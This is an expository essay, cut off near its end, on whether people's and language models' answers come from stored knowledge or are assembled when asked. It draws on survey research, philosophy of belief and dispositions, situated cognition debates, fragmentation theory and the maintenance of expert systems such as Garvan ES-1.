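# Whether stated knowledge is stable or assembled for the occasion, and what questioning can reveal

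## Two accounts of where an answer comes from

When a person answers a question, they may be reporting something they already knew or believed, or they may have put the answer together on the spot. Psychologists, philosophers and survey researchers have disagreed for decades about which usually happens. The disagreement now extends to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It concerns stated knowledge, which is what a person or system says is true when asked, as distinct from whatever produced the answer.

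In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a co-author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

The model probably had no information about the birthday. Yet each reply was a real calendar date in the right format, so it was not pure noise. If all three replies had been 15 June, they would have been just as wrong, but an observer who didn't know the right date might well have credited the model with a definite, if mistaken, belief. People's answers are no easier to interpret. Suppose a woman tells an interviewer in March that the council should license street musicians, and in May that it should not, though nothing relevant has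 happened in between. She may have changed her mind, or she may have had no view until the interviewer asked.

### Reading out and putting together

On the stored account, a speaker who answers a question is reporting something they already held in that form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a common "warehouse model" of memory that works this way. In one of its examples, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, then recalls it while watching a video about molluscs and tells someone else. Philosophers call such a belief occurrent while the person has it in mind and dispositional, or standing, the rest of the time. *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a paper on opinion polling, compares the process to a vending machine, where the customer enters a code, an arm fetches the matching item, and paying by card instead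 of cash doesn't change which item comes out.

On the assembled account, the speaker builds the answer when asked, using smaller materials and the situation. The social psychologist Norbert Schwarz defends this view for likes and dislikes in *Attitude Construction* (2007) and links it to situated cognition, a family of views that treat knowing as activity fitted to a setting. *How We Do Things with Surveys* compares answering to playing an arcade claw-crane game. The claw drops into a jumble of prizes, and what it brings up depends on the mix in the box and on where the player steers. The prizes correspond to the considerations that survey researchers describe respondents as sampling.

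Both accounts involve memory. Schwarz grants that a person may remember an earlier judgment and use it as one input to a new one. The accounts differ on whether the answer came from an item in memory that already had the same content before the question was asked.

The storage account also needs some assembly. Most people believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and fewer than eleven, but memory is unlikely to hold a separate entry for each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of storage usually reply that people explicitly store one fact, that there are eight planets, and can quickly derive the others. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, objects that this reply counts too many things as beliefs. A number divides by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Anyone who knows this rule can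 quickly work out that 112 does not divide by 3, but it seems wrong to say that they believed it before doing the sum, when they were only disposed to believe it. The two accounts are better treated as the ends of a scale, with many ordinary answers somewhere along it.

### Dispositions, and tests that mislead

A disposition is a tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, and it can exist even when those conditions are absent, as salt is soluble even in a dry jar. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to occur. If knowing something is at least partly a disposition to answer correctly, a question can reveal knowledge that was already there, just as putting salt in water reveals that it is soluble.

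Philosophers have collected cases in which such a test gives the wrong result. In one, a device called a fink makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so current flows on contact though the wire was dead a moment earlier. Similarly, someone asked whether 112 divides by 3 will know the answer because they were asked. A mask prevents a disposition from showing. Packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking when struck, and a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong keeps the opinion private. A mimicker produces the expected response without the disposition. If someone who hates styrofoam hears a knock on a styrofoam dish and tears it apart, the dish breaks after being struck but isn't fragile. Similarly, a pupil may give the right answer by reading it off the teacher's face.

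One reply is to specify the conditions more precisely, by saying that the packed glass is disposed to break if struck without its packing. This precision also helps questioners, since "she knows it" usually leaves out who was asking and in what words. But it does not settle where the answer comes from. Someone disposed to say "eight" when asked how many planets there are may be recalling a stored sentence or quickly counting outwards from Mercury.

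### Storage and stability are different questions

The origin of an answer is distinct from its stability, which is how far the same source gives the same answer across times, wordings and settings. Some stored answers are stable and others vary, and the same is true of answers assembled on the spot. It is therefore a mistake, though an easy one, to infer that a repeated answer was stored or that a changed answer was made up.

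A memorised phone number is stored and stable. A sum done in the head, such as 17 + 26, is assembled and stable, because most adults haven't memorised the answer but still get 43 every time. A familiar name that we sometimes can't recall is stored and variable. Remembering it on the walk home from the party shows that it was in memory all along. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says more generally that some standing beliefs are easier to access than others, and that different prompts trigger recall differently. An opinion on an obscure policy is assembled and variable, because different things come to mind on different days.

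Consistency is therefore not proof that an answer was stored, and people may answer inconsistently about things they know. According to Schwarz, assembled answers repeat when the setting brings up the same material both times, when it supplies nothing relevant and the person falls back on what always comes to mind, or when new material happens to support the same answer. Using a piece of information also makes it easier to recall next time, so repeated questioning can produce some of the stability that researchers observe.

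Response times are of limited use for finding out which fact a person stores. Schwitzgebel considers whether people might respond faster to a question about beer in the fridge than to one about the brand, but he doubts that anyone could separate that effect from the time it takes to process the words.

Correctness about arbitrary facts is a better clue. A person can't work out a phone number from other things they know, so someone who gives the right one must have got it from somewhere. Birthdays are nearly as good because, as Kalai and colleagues note, each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. If the question did not give the date away and nobody looked it up, one correct birthday is better evidence of storage than a hundred correct sums. Opinions can't be checked this way because they have no right answer.

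### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for applying them. Training sets the weights, which do not change in ordinary use. The prompt is the text the model responds to. The context window is all the text the model takes into account at a given moment, including the conversation so far.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how a language model produces text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Some layers bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and others combine and enrich it. The model then estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to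 the text and repeats the procedure.

The random draw alone can make a model's answers inconsistent. If the model gives one date a probability of 60% and another 40%, and is asked twice separately, its answers will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Someone who asks only once sees a single date, not the probabilities.

A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token. Even then, outputs vary in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All of them gave Feynman's date of birth as 11 May 1918, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Such differences arise mainly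 because the number of requests a server handles together changes, which alters the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds the results. When the engineers removed that dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Queens is part of New York City, so answers with different wording may still make the same claim. The engineers' repair made the output fully repeatable without adding any facts to the weights, so a model run that way could give Kalai the same wrong birthday on every run.

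Strictly speaking, a language model computes every answer, even those it gets right every time. The view that answers are stored can still hold in a looser sense, if training has fixed an association so firmly that any reasonable prompt brings it out. In an example from Beckmann and Butlin, the words "Michael Jordan plays" lead to "basketball" because the layers retrieve a link that the weights already contain.

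The game of twenty questions is at the other extreme. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out that a chatbot in the same role doesn't commit to an object. It generates one only when it has to reveal it, and sometimes names a quite different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a lesson for students, limits this point to games played without an external constraint. Writing the object in the context window at the start would be such a constraint, because the chatbot would then have an object to reveal.

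### Model and instance

In everyday use, the word "model" covers several things. Strictly, the model is the fixed set of trained weights, and an instance is those weights together with one particular context. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance to distinguish it from the hardware, because a machine in New York may process one step of a conversation and a machine in Texas the next. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. One of his reasons, as Beckmann and Butlin report it, is that an instance changes during a conversation while the model does not.

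The distinction determines what repeating a question tests. If a user tells a chatbot Kalai's birthday, that instance can repeat the date for the rest of the conversation. A new conversation won't have the date unless the product carries notes across, because the weights never changed. Whether the chatbot knows the birthday therefore depends on whether "the chatbot" means the instance or the weights.

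Repeating a question within one conversation is also a poor test of the weights, because the model can copy its earlier answer from the context. Using separate conversations avoids this problem. To do the same with a person, an interviewer would have to erase the person's memory of the first interview before starting the second.

Products add further layers. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes the model from a single run, a conversation and the scaffold, which is the software around the model. If the scaffold ran a web search, the answer may have come from storage outside the model.

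### What each account predicts

| What the questioner does | Stored account | Assembled account |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | Same answer, with occasional failures of recall | Same answer if the same material comes up; otherwise drift, most of all where the material conflicts |
| Rewords it, keeping the meaning | Same answer, provided the respondent understands the words | The answer shifts towards whatever the new words bring to mind |
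| Asks in another setting | Same content; the setting affects only recall and willingness to speak | The answer moves with the setting, in a direction one can work out beforehand |
| Challenges the answer | A firm answer holds, or returns later in any setting | The challenge joins the material; the old answer returns mainly when the old setting does |

Defenders of storage also have a subtler account, which Schwarz attributes to the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. They treat an attitude as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the pattern across several answers. Each answer reflects both the attitude and the setting, so rewording a question may well change the answer, but a person's answers should still scatter around a fixed average. Answers assembled on the spot from a steady mix of material would also have a stable average, so Schwarz thinks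 no critical experiment can decide between the accounts. He prefers assembly because it explains both stability and change with fewer assumptions. His argument concerns attitudes, and it is much weaker for memorized facts such as phone numbers.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about how people respond to a challenge and to a change of wording. If a person has a firm stored view, it should withstand both. Schwarz expects that the same person may resist an argument but give way to a change of wording, because people scrutinise an argument that someone is openly pressing on them, whereas thoughts that a question has brought to mind feel like their own. A language model receives both the question and the challenge as text in its context window, so applying this explanation to models would need separate evidence.

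A changed answer may also have little to do with knowledge. *How We Do Things with Surveys* describes a hypothetical citizen who crashes the car while rushing to the polls, never votes, and tells the interviewer "I voted" to convey a sense of civic duty. Someone who backs down when challenged may likewise be trying to avoid an argument. Asking again later, without the challenge and in a setting unlike the original one, helps. If the person returns to the old answer in the new setting, that supports the stored account, but if they return to it only in the original setting, that supports the assembled account.

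## Philosophical arguments about whether knowledge exists before the question

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that do a specialist's work by applying if-then rules. They got many of the rules by questioning specialists, and often described this as transferring rules that were already in the expert's memory. William Clancey had worked on such programs, including some that grew out of MYCIN, which recommended treatments for infectious diseases. By the early 1990s he had come to think that the interviews had created the rules rather than transferred them.

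Some critics replied that nobody had ever believed knowledge was literally stored, and that a cognitive model only describes what people do. Clancey (1992), in *Representations of Knowing*, answered with a long list of quotations showing that the stored account had serious defenders, some of whom meant it literally. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had confessed in 1972 to "a strong premonition" that human mental programs are organised much like the rule systems in their models. A 1982 book on tutoring programs said that much expertise "resides in the heads of tutors" without ever having been put into words.

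### Clancey's argument

Clancey's alternative is a form of situated cognition. Put as premises and conclusions, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Rules, plans and definitions are things that people make by speaking, writing or drawing, and that somebody then has to interpret.
2. An observer may be able to describe a person's behaviour with a set of rules, but the fit does not show that the rules were in the person's head.
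3. The brain produces each act, including each act of speaking, as a new coordination of perceiving and moving. It does not look up a description first.
4. So an expert who states a rule is making a description, not retrieving one.
5. So knowledge is not a collection of items, and nobody can draw up an inventory of what a person knows.

The claim about observers is the strongest part. Children speak grammatically before anyone teaches them grammar, and a linguist can write down rules that their sentences follow, but this alone does not show that the children were consulting those rules. The claim about interpretation also has good support from Clancey's own field. MYCIN had a rule that treated a pregnant patient as a "compromised host", someone less able to resist infection. Clancey (1993) points out in *Situated Action* that the person at the keyboard still had to decide whether a woman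 who had missed a period counted as pregnant, a judgment that applying the rule required but the program did not contain.

The third premise is much less secure. Clancey takes it from theories of the brain that were current at the time, especially Gerald Edelman's, and he presents his version as a highly simplified set of hypotheses. He also argues that people rephrase and revise as they write and talk, which would be odd if they were only reading out a finished statement. Rephrasing shows that people often assemble their wording, but not that they assemble the content as well. Someone can try three ways of saying that the museum shuts on Mondays without ever doubting the day.

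In *A Tutorial on Situated Learning*, Clancey (1995) calls knowledge "an analytic abstraction, like energy", rather than a substance that someone could hold. The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that knowledge is absent before the question, because an abstraction may still describe something that already exists. A stretched spring, for example, has a definite amount of energy before anyone releases it, and an engineer can calculate that amount.

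### Plans and cottage cheese

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied people struggling with photocopier instructions, supplied one of the best-known examples in situated cognition. She considered a canoeist who plans a route down some rapids, and argued that the canoeist abandons the plan once in the water and relies on skill. In her view, plans help people prepare for action and account for it afterwards, but they don't generate it.

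*Cognition as Situational Inquiry* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2015) summarises Jean Lave's main observation from her studies of arithmetic, that the same people do it differently in different settings. Skill at written tests did not carry over to the supermarket as schools assume. Lave concluded that cognition is "stretched over" mind, body, activity and setting, and that psychologists who test people in a laboratory are wrong to ignore that the laboratory is also a setting.

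In her most famous case, a dieter had to measure out three-quarters of two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese. Multiplying the fractions gives half a cup. The dieter instead measured out two-thirds of a cup, spread the cheese into a circle and cut away a quarter. If an interviewer had asked him beforehand how much cheese that would be, he might have had no answer, even though he could serve the right amount.

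The dieter's case is good evidence that a person can solve a problem without first stating the solution, but weaker evidence that the dieter used no general knowledge. Clancey takes the dieter's confidence as a sign of mathematical understanding that went beyond the cheese problem. He criticises Lave for leaving out the individual's psychology, and says of such understanding that "Conceptual organizers do get reused, but they are always adapted." This is a large concession, because anything a person reuses must have existed before they reuse it.

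### Vera and Simon's reply

In *Situated Action*, part of the same journal exchange as Clancey's paper, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that none of this threatened the older approach. They defined a physical symbol system as one that can store patterns, compare them, and act differently depending on whether they match. Such a system takes in information from its surroundings and can respond at once, with or without a plan.

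On this definition, skilled canoeing poses no difficulty. Most human plans are strategies for responding to different circumstances, so a good plan for the rapids includes ways of getting back on course. The definition also allows for experts who are unaware of following rules. An experienced driver who rounds a bend doesn't think about the steering wheel, but could still be following a rule such as "if the road curves left, turn left", with a great deal of unconscious processing before and after it. Vera and Simon thought their opponents had confused using symbols with being aware of using them.

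Their most useful example is the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a pile of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the pile to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Vera and Simon describe two programs that solve it.

The planning program works from a list of goals in memory. To move three disks, it plans to clear away the upper two, move the largest, and put the two back on top. It never has to look at the pegs. The looking program works from the current position of the disks instead of a list of goals. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and tries to move it there. If another disk is in the way, it tries to move the largest obstructing disk to the remaining peg, and so on until it finds a move it can make. Suppose all three disks are on peg A and the target is peg C. The middle disk is on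 top of the large one, so the program tries to move the middle disk to B. The small disk is on top of that, so the program moves the small disk to C and looks again.

If somebody rearranges the disks during a break, the looking program can continue but the planning program cannot. Human beginners often use something like the looking method and tend to shift towards planning whole sequences as they improve.

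The looking program has no next move to report until it looks at the pegs, because it assembles every answer from the current situation. But all its answers come from a few rules that stay the same before, during and after the question. So the fact that a description is made on the spot does not show that nothing stable lies behind it.

### What remains in dispute

Clancey rejected the reply. He thought Vera and Simon used the word "symbol" so broadly, for vending machines, cats and people alike, that it explained nothing about any of them. He also distinguished symbols that a person creates and interprets, such as a sentence on a page, from structures that only a scientist reads as a code, such as DNA, which carries information for a biologist but has no meaning to the organism. The Tower of Hanoi programs start from a puzzle that someone else has already divided into disks, pegs and legal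 moves. People have to work out for themselves that there is a problem and what kind of problem it is, and, unlike the looking program, they learn as they go.

These are fair objections to the claim that human thought consists of symbol processing, but they don't restore the step that the looking program blocks. Clancey's own theory also includes some stability, since each use of a neural pathway strengthens it and makes the brain more likely to use it again. He allows that some maps in the language areas of the brain may be stable too. *Situated cognition* concludes that Vera and Simon rebut many of their opponents' claims but miss a reading that may contain an insight. One reading that survives their reply is that whatever lies behind an answer need not have the same form as the answer. For example, an expert may state a rule in a new sentence made for the interviewer while drawing on habits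 and discriminations that have not changed for years.

Individual cases can't easily refute either side. Clancey objects that when an expert says something the model did not predict, people who think knowledge is stored can add the missing item and claim it was stored all along. The objection is justified, but the view that knowledge is always adapted to the occasion is just as hard to refute, because no two occasions are identical. Better evidence would have to come from a prediction made in advance, or from a long record of the same people restating the same knowledge, such as the records engineers left as expert systems grew.

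### Belief without a stored sentence

Philosophers can say that a belief existed before the question without saying that a sentence did. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that it is a mistake to look behind intelligent behaviour for a hidden copy of it. In his view, people who reason aloud or compare cases on paper are not repeating a similar performance that took place inside them. Clancey relies on Ryle for this point and for the claim that a person must already know how to act in order to put a rule into words.

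If belief is nothing more than a set of dispositions, it can exist before the question even if the account of beliefs as stored sentences is false. On this view, someone believes that a bridge is closed if they would take another route, warn a friend, be surprised to see a lorry crossing it, and say "closed" if asked. A person can have all these dispositions while asleep and without storing a sentence about the bridge.

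A disposition to give the right answer is only one part of the pattern, so this account need not treat the answer to the sum about 112 and 3 as a belief before the person has worked it out. A person who already believed that 112 does not divide by 3 would not start sharing out 112 sweets equally among three children and be surprised to have one left over. Someone who does so could find the answer but lacked most of the other dispositions. An interviewer who only asks questions will find it hard to tell these two people apart.

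Some people also have conflicting dispositions. Eric Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent, but whose unguarded reactions are systematically racist. When she helps choose an office manager, the black applicants don't strike her as the brightest, even when they are. Schwitzgebel says she is in an in-between state that neither "believes" nor "does not believe" describes well. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use her case to show why we would mispredict her behavior from a simple list of beliefs.

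Juliet's stated view might be perfectly stable, in that she would give the same answer month after month, however the question was worded, and would defend it when challenged. Her answers would then be good evidence of what she will say but poor evidence of how she will treat job applicants. Whether a person's statements are consistent with each other is therefore a separate question from whether they are consistent with the person's conduct.

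### Beliefs as an interpreter would assign them

Interpretationists, the best known of whom are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, explain belief from the viewpoint of someone trying to make sense of a creature's behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define the view as holding that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The theory does not require each belief to match a particular item inside the system.

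Without some restriction, a thermometer might count as having beliefs about the temperature. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett answers that talk of beliefs must explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Saying that the thermometer thinks it is warm adds nothing, because the expansion of the liquid already explains the reading. But attributing beliefs to a chess opponent or a colleague helps a great deal in explaining what they do.

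Decision theory offers a more exact version. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, cites a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. If an agent's choices are coherent enough, the agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, and we can call those probabilities its beliefs. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. She acts as if the probability of rain were 0.3, even if she has never thought of that number. The theorem doesn't explain where the 0.3 comes from, and it applies only if the choices are coherent. For language models, coherence has to be tested by checking whether many separate answers fit one underlying belief.

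Interpretationism makes it fairly easy for AI systems to have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, have beliefs according to every viable interpretationist theory and every viable theory that identifies belief with dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require more, and examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, respond to the general trend of looking inside models. They argue that such methods are too fragile to rely on alone, and that claims about a model's beliefs should rest on its behaviour.

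Even someone who thinks that belief is entirely a matter of behaviour has to count what the system would have done, so a single transcript can't settle what it believes. For example, ten answers from a chatbot playing twenty questions may all fit the hypothesis that it has a teapot in mind. If an observer reran the ending and got a teapot, then a kettle, then a vase, that hypothesis would fail.

Simon Goldstein, in a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, describes a view he shares with Harvey Lederman that each conversation with a model is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs that belongs to the model as a whole. Opposite answers in two conversations would then resemble a disagreement between two people and would not show that either agent had changed its mind.

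On Goldstein and Lederman's view, a belief belongs to the agent in a conversation, while the weights and their tendency to produce a given answer belong to the model. If a user's question opens the conversation, the weights and that tendency already existed, but the agent that answers did not, so its belief did not exist either. Other philosophers would not attribute beliefs to an agent of this kind. *Fictionalism about Personas* treats the assistant as a fictional character generated by the model, so the question of what it believed before the conversation, like the question of what Hamlet had for breakfast, would have no answer.

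### Knowing for one purpose and not for another

The arguments so far assume that a person either has a piece of knowledge or lacks it. David Lewis in 1982 and Robert Stalnaker in 1984 suggested that minds are often more divided than that, and Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea, which philosophers call fragmentation, into a detailed theory. On their view, a complete description of what someone knows must include what the person can use the information for.

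Elga and Rayo think human memory often works like a telephone directory, in which the way entries are sorted affects how easily a reader can find information. A directory sorted by name contains the same entries as one sorted by number. A reader can use it to find Beatrice Ogden's number in seconds, but might have to go through hundreds of pages to find out whose number is 545-3899. In their example, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. He answers at once that she is the person in 23-H when someone asks how he knows her, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he tries to remember and can't.

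Suppose we describe Jack's mind with a plain list of beliefs. If "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" is on the list, we would predict that he can answer both questions, and if it isn't, that he can answer neither. Both predictions are wrong, so the description has to include the conditions under which Jack can access the information.

A word puzzle shows the same thing more sharply. A woman is trying to complete an English word of six letters, of which she has only the last two:

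_ _ _ _ M T

She gets nowhere. Yet she reads and writes "dreamt" without difficulty, and if a friend told her that it was an English word ending in MT, she might well say that she knew that already. Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table, which pairs each kind of situation with the information available in it. A simplified table for her would look like this:

| Situation | What she can produce |
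|---|---|
| She reads "I dreamt about the sea" | She recognises the word at once |
| A friend asks her to spell "dreamt" | D-R-E-A-M-T |
| A friend asks whether "dreamt" ends in MT | Yes |
| She sees four blanks followed by MT | Nothing |
| She sees the same blanks with "dreamt" already on her mind | DREA |

Elga and Rayo say that when the answer comes to her, information she had all along becomes available for a new purpose, and she learns no new fact about English. They acknowledge that others would say she has also learned something new. Either way, her failure to fill in the blanks was poor evidence that she didn't know the word, and a questioner who had asked only for six-letter words ending in MT would have underestimated her vocabulary.

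### The view that belief forms only on being asked

Some philosophers would instead say that Jack has no belief about who lives in 23-H before anyone asks, and that he quickly forms one when he hears his neighbour's name. This is close to the assembled account, and Elga and Rayo answer it with a dilemma. Something about Jack before the question must explain why the right apartment number comes to him so easily. If these philosophers deny this, their account of his mind omits his memories. If they say that he had a memory which became a belief when he recalled it, they must also specify which questions bring the memory back and which do not, and that amounts to giving an access table.

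The dilemma counts against the view that nothing relevant existed before the question, but it does not show that Jack had the answer in finished form. Elga and Rayo say this explicitly, and borrow an analogy from the logician Rohit Parikh. A customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the shop takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. An access table likewise records what a person can produce and how readily, but not whether they store it or make it.

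Fragmentation is therefore compatible with both the stored and assembled accounts, but it changes what counts as evidence for them. An answer that changes with the setting would normally suggest assembly. But Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, yet confidently sketches a fat, clean-shaven man when working with a police artist. Each response might be stable and come from something stored. A second witness could have the reverse pattern. Describing both witnesses as "confused about the beard" would be true, but it would miss that they give opposite answers in each setting.

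What people do can likewise differ from what they say. One patient with brain damage could not report the angle of a slot, or hold a card at the matching angle, but turned the card correctly when asked to put it through the slot. Most cyclists turn right by first steering slightly left, but if asked how they turn, most will say they steer right first. A cyclist's account of steering may be stable and sincere but wrong, while the knowledge they use to keep the bicycle upright goes unstated.

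### Why one set of beliefs is not enough

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives a more formal argument for dividing the mind up. Standard decision theory gives each person a single set of probabilities and requires them to be certain of every logical truth. In the paper's example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem in the next few seconds, and the solution is on a note within easy reach. Obviously Watson may look at the note, but the standard theory implies that he is already certain of the solution, so looking would be a waste of effort.

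An obvious repair is to require only that people get the easy steps right. Write *q*(A) for how confident someone is in A. If A obviously implies B, a reasonable person should have *q*(A) ≤ *q*(B). Nobody should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. The trouble is that a long proof is a chain of easy steps, from A₁ to A₂ and so on to Aₙ. Someone who gets each step right has

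*q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(A₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ),

and so *q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(Aₙ). They are at least as confident in the remote conclusion as in the starting point, though they may never have thought of the proof. With a single set of probabilities, getting all the easy steps right means getting the hard ones right too.

Elga and Rayo's solution is to give a person several sets of probabilities, one for each condition *c*. In that condition, the person should choose whatever maximises expected utility according to the probabilities *P*c. If there is only one condition, this is the standard rule. As the person's attention moves along a proof, new obvious information becomes available, and the conclusion becomes available only at the end. The theory thus gives a clear sense in which a pupil led through a proof did not already know the theorem, even if every step was obvious once the teacher pointed to it.

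An access table can also be too flexible. If every possible question gets its own row, the table will fit any pattern of answers, including random ones, and explain none of them. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to capture what the person does and coarse enough to give a systematic description. This standard leaves some judgment to the theorist, but it suggests keeping a row only if it predicts answers to further questions of the same kind. For example, the witness's "line-up" row should hold for new line-ups with new faces.

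Others think that the tables explain too little. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (not the psychologist Norbert Schwarz) argues that understanding such failures requires a model of how people store and retrieve information, and that many formal theories describe only the surface. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival approach based on how the mind processes its representations. The table may be enough to predict Jack's next answer, but it is not enough to determine whether he retrieved his neighbour's apartment number or reconstructed it.

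### Are concepts made for the occasion?

The same dispute exists about the meanings of single words. People generally treat some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin as a more typical bird than an ostrich, and psychologists call this ordering graded structure. In 1987 Lawrence Barsalou argued that the ordering varies between people and from one occasion to another. If a person's idea of a bird were a fixed entry in memory, one would expect that person's ordering to stay the same.

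Vera and Simon cite Barsalou's work when they discuss how an object's use shapes our concept of it. People asked to list the properties of money tend to say that it buys things, is made of paper and, in America, is green. They rarely say that it burns. But when asked what they would rescue from a house fire, they almost always include money. The fact that banknotes burn was available for planning an escape but did not appear on the list, which is what an access table would record.

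Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan take the most radical position, that *all* concepts are made for the occasion. In their view, a concept is whatever a person brings to mind in order to think about a category, and this differs from one occasion to the next. So people make their concepts afresh each time, and there is no permanent concept of money, for example, for them to draw on. Edouard Machery disagrees. He thinks that some information about a category comes to mind by default, whatever the context, and that this default information is the concept.

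The disagreement is partly over the word "concept". Casasanto and Lupyan use it for everything a person thinks of on a given occasion, which will vary, while Machery uses it only for the stable part that comes up every time. Both sides could accept that a shopper thinks of money differently from someone fleeing a fire.

Part of the disagreement is factual and would remain even if the definition changed. If Machery is right, the thought that money buys things should come to mind quickly even when it is useless, such as when someone is choosing paper to light a stove. If Casasanto and Lupyan are right, even the most familiar property should depend on the setting and fade when nothing in the setting calls for it. Asking people to list properties in a laboratory can't distinguish these possibilities, because the request is itself a setting that strongly favours whatever people usually say about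 money. Nor would the lack of a default core show that people start from nothing, since someone who forms a new concept of money at the scene of a fire must already know that paper burns.

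## What maintaining expert systems showed about revised knowledge

Engineers kept changing the rules of some expert systems for years after the programs went into use. Their records show how specialists repeatedly had to restate and correct what they had told the engineers, which a single interview can't reveal.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain that the word "expert" implied a narrow speciality as well as competence, and that a program often succeeded because its task was so narrow. A narrow task also looked possible to finish. A knowledge engineer, whose job was to turn expertise into rules, would interview the expert at length before writing the program. According to Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, builders expected this to produce a complete model of what was in the expert's head, so they gave little thought to maintenance.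 If knowledge consists of rules that stay true from year to year and from one expert to the next, collecting them may be slow but should eventually end.

Builders of expert systems called the difficulty of collecting rules the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. They attributed it to experts who had no time, did not want to help or could not put everything relevant into words. A group in Sydney reached a different explanation after several years of trying to keep one program up to date.

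### Garvan ES-1

The program, Garvan ES-1, read thyroid test results and added a clinical comment to help the patient's general practitioner. It was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use and interpreted about 6,000 reports a year. Its builders maintained it from 1984 until at least 1989.

The rules changed in those years, even though thyroid disease and the laboratory unit whose results the program interpreted did not. Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, reports that the rules began as simple, separate pieces of knowledge and became complicated and confusing. There was always another major insight into the domain, another conceptual error to correct or another significant addition to make.

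Paul Compton, who had worked on the program, and R. Jansen thought the trouble came from how experts respond when an engineer asks them for a reason. In Compton and Jansen (1990), *Diabetes expert systems*, they argue that experts never report how they reached a decision, but justify why it is correct. The justification is accurate and adequate in the context where the expert gives it, but it varies markedly with context, and the difficulties begin when an engineer uses it in a different one.

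Suppose a zoologist says that an animal is a frog, and a visitor who thought it might be a leopard asks why. "Because it croaks" is a good answer, but "if it croaks, it is a frog" is wrong as a general rule because toads croak too. The zoologist may have known this, but neither person was thinking about toads.

This explains very well why the rules needed so many repairs, but the word "never" goes further than the evidence. Richards describes how experts at the Garvan Institute typically looked at a case, made a recommendation and named some features of the case only when prompted. A reason given afterwards may still be the one that led to the conclusion, and a maintenance record can't rule that out. The record does show that the reasons were incomplete as general rules.

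Incomplete rules can work for a long time if they are used only in their original context. Menzies cites a survey of five expert systems in everyday use, all of which worked despite numerous logical faults, apparently because everyday cases never reached the faulty parts. He also cites an expert who could not solve a problem over the telephone but solved it instantly on entering the room where it had occurred. An engineer who had interviewed that expert by telephone would have learned very little.

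### Menzies's test

Menzies wanted to turn the dispute over situated cognition into something engineers could measure, and began by dividing the view into weak and strong versions. The weak version is close to Clancey's theory, and Menzies set out to test one part of it, the claim that knowledge changes as people apply it. According to the strong version, programs built from explicit symbols are the wrong approach altogether, and researchers should replace them with something more like a set of procedures.

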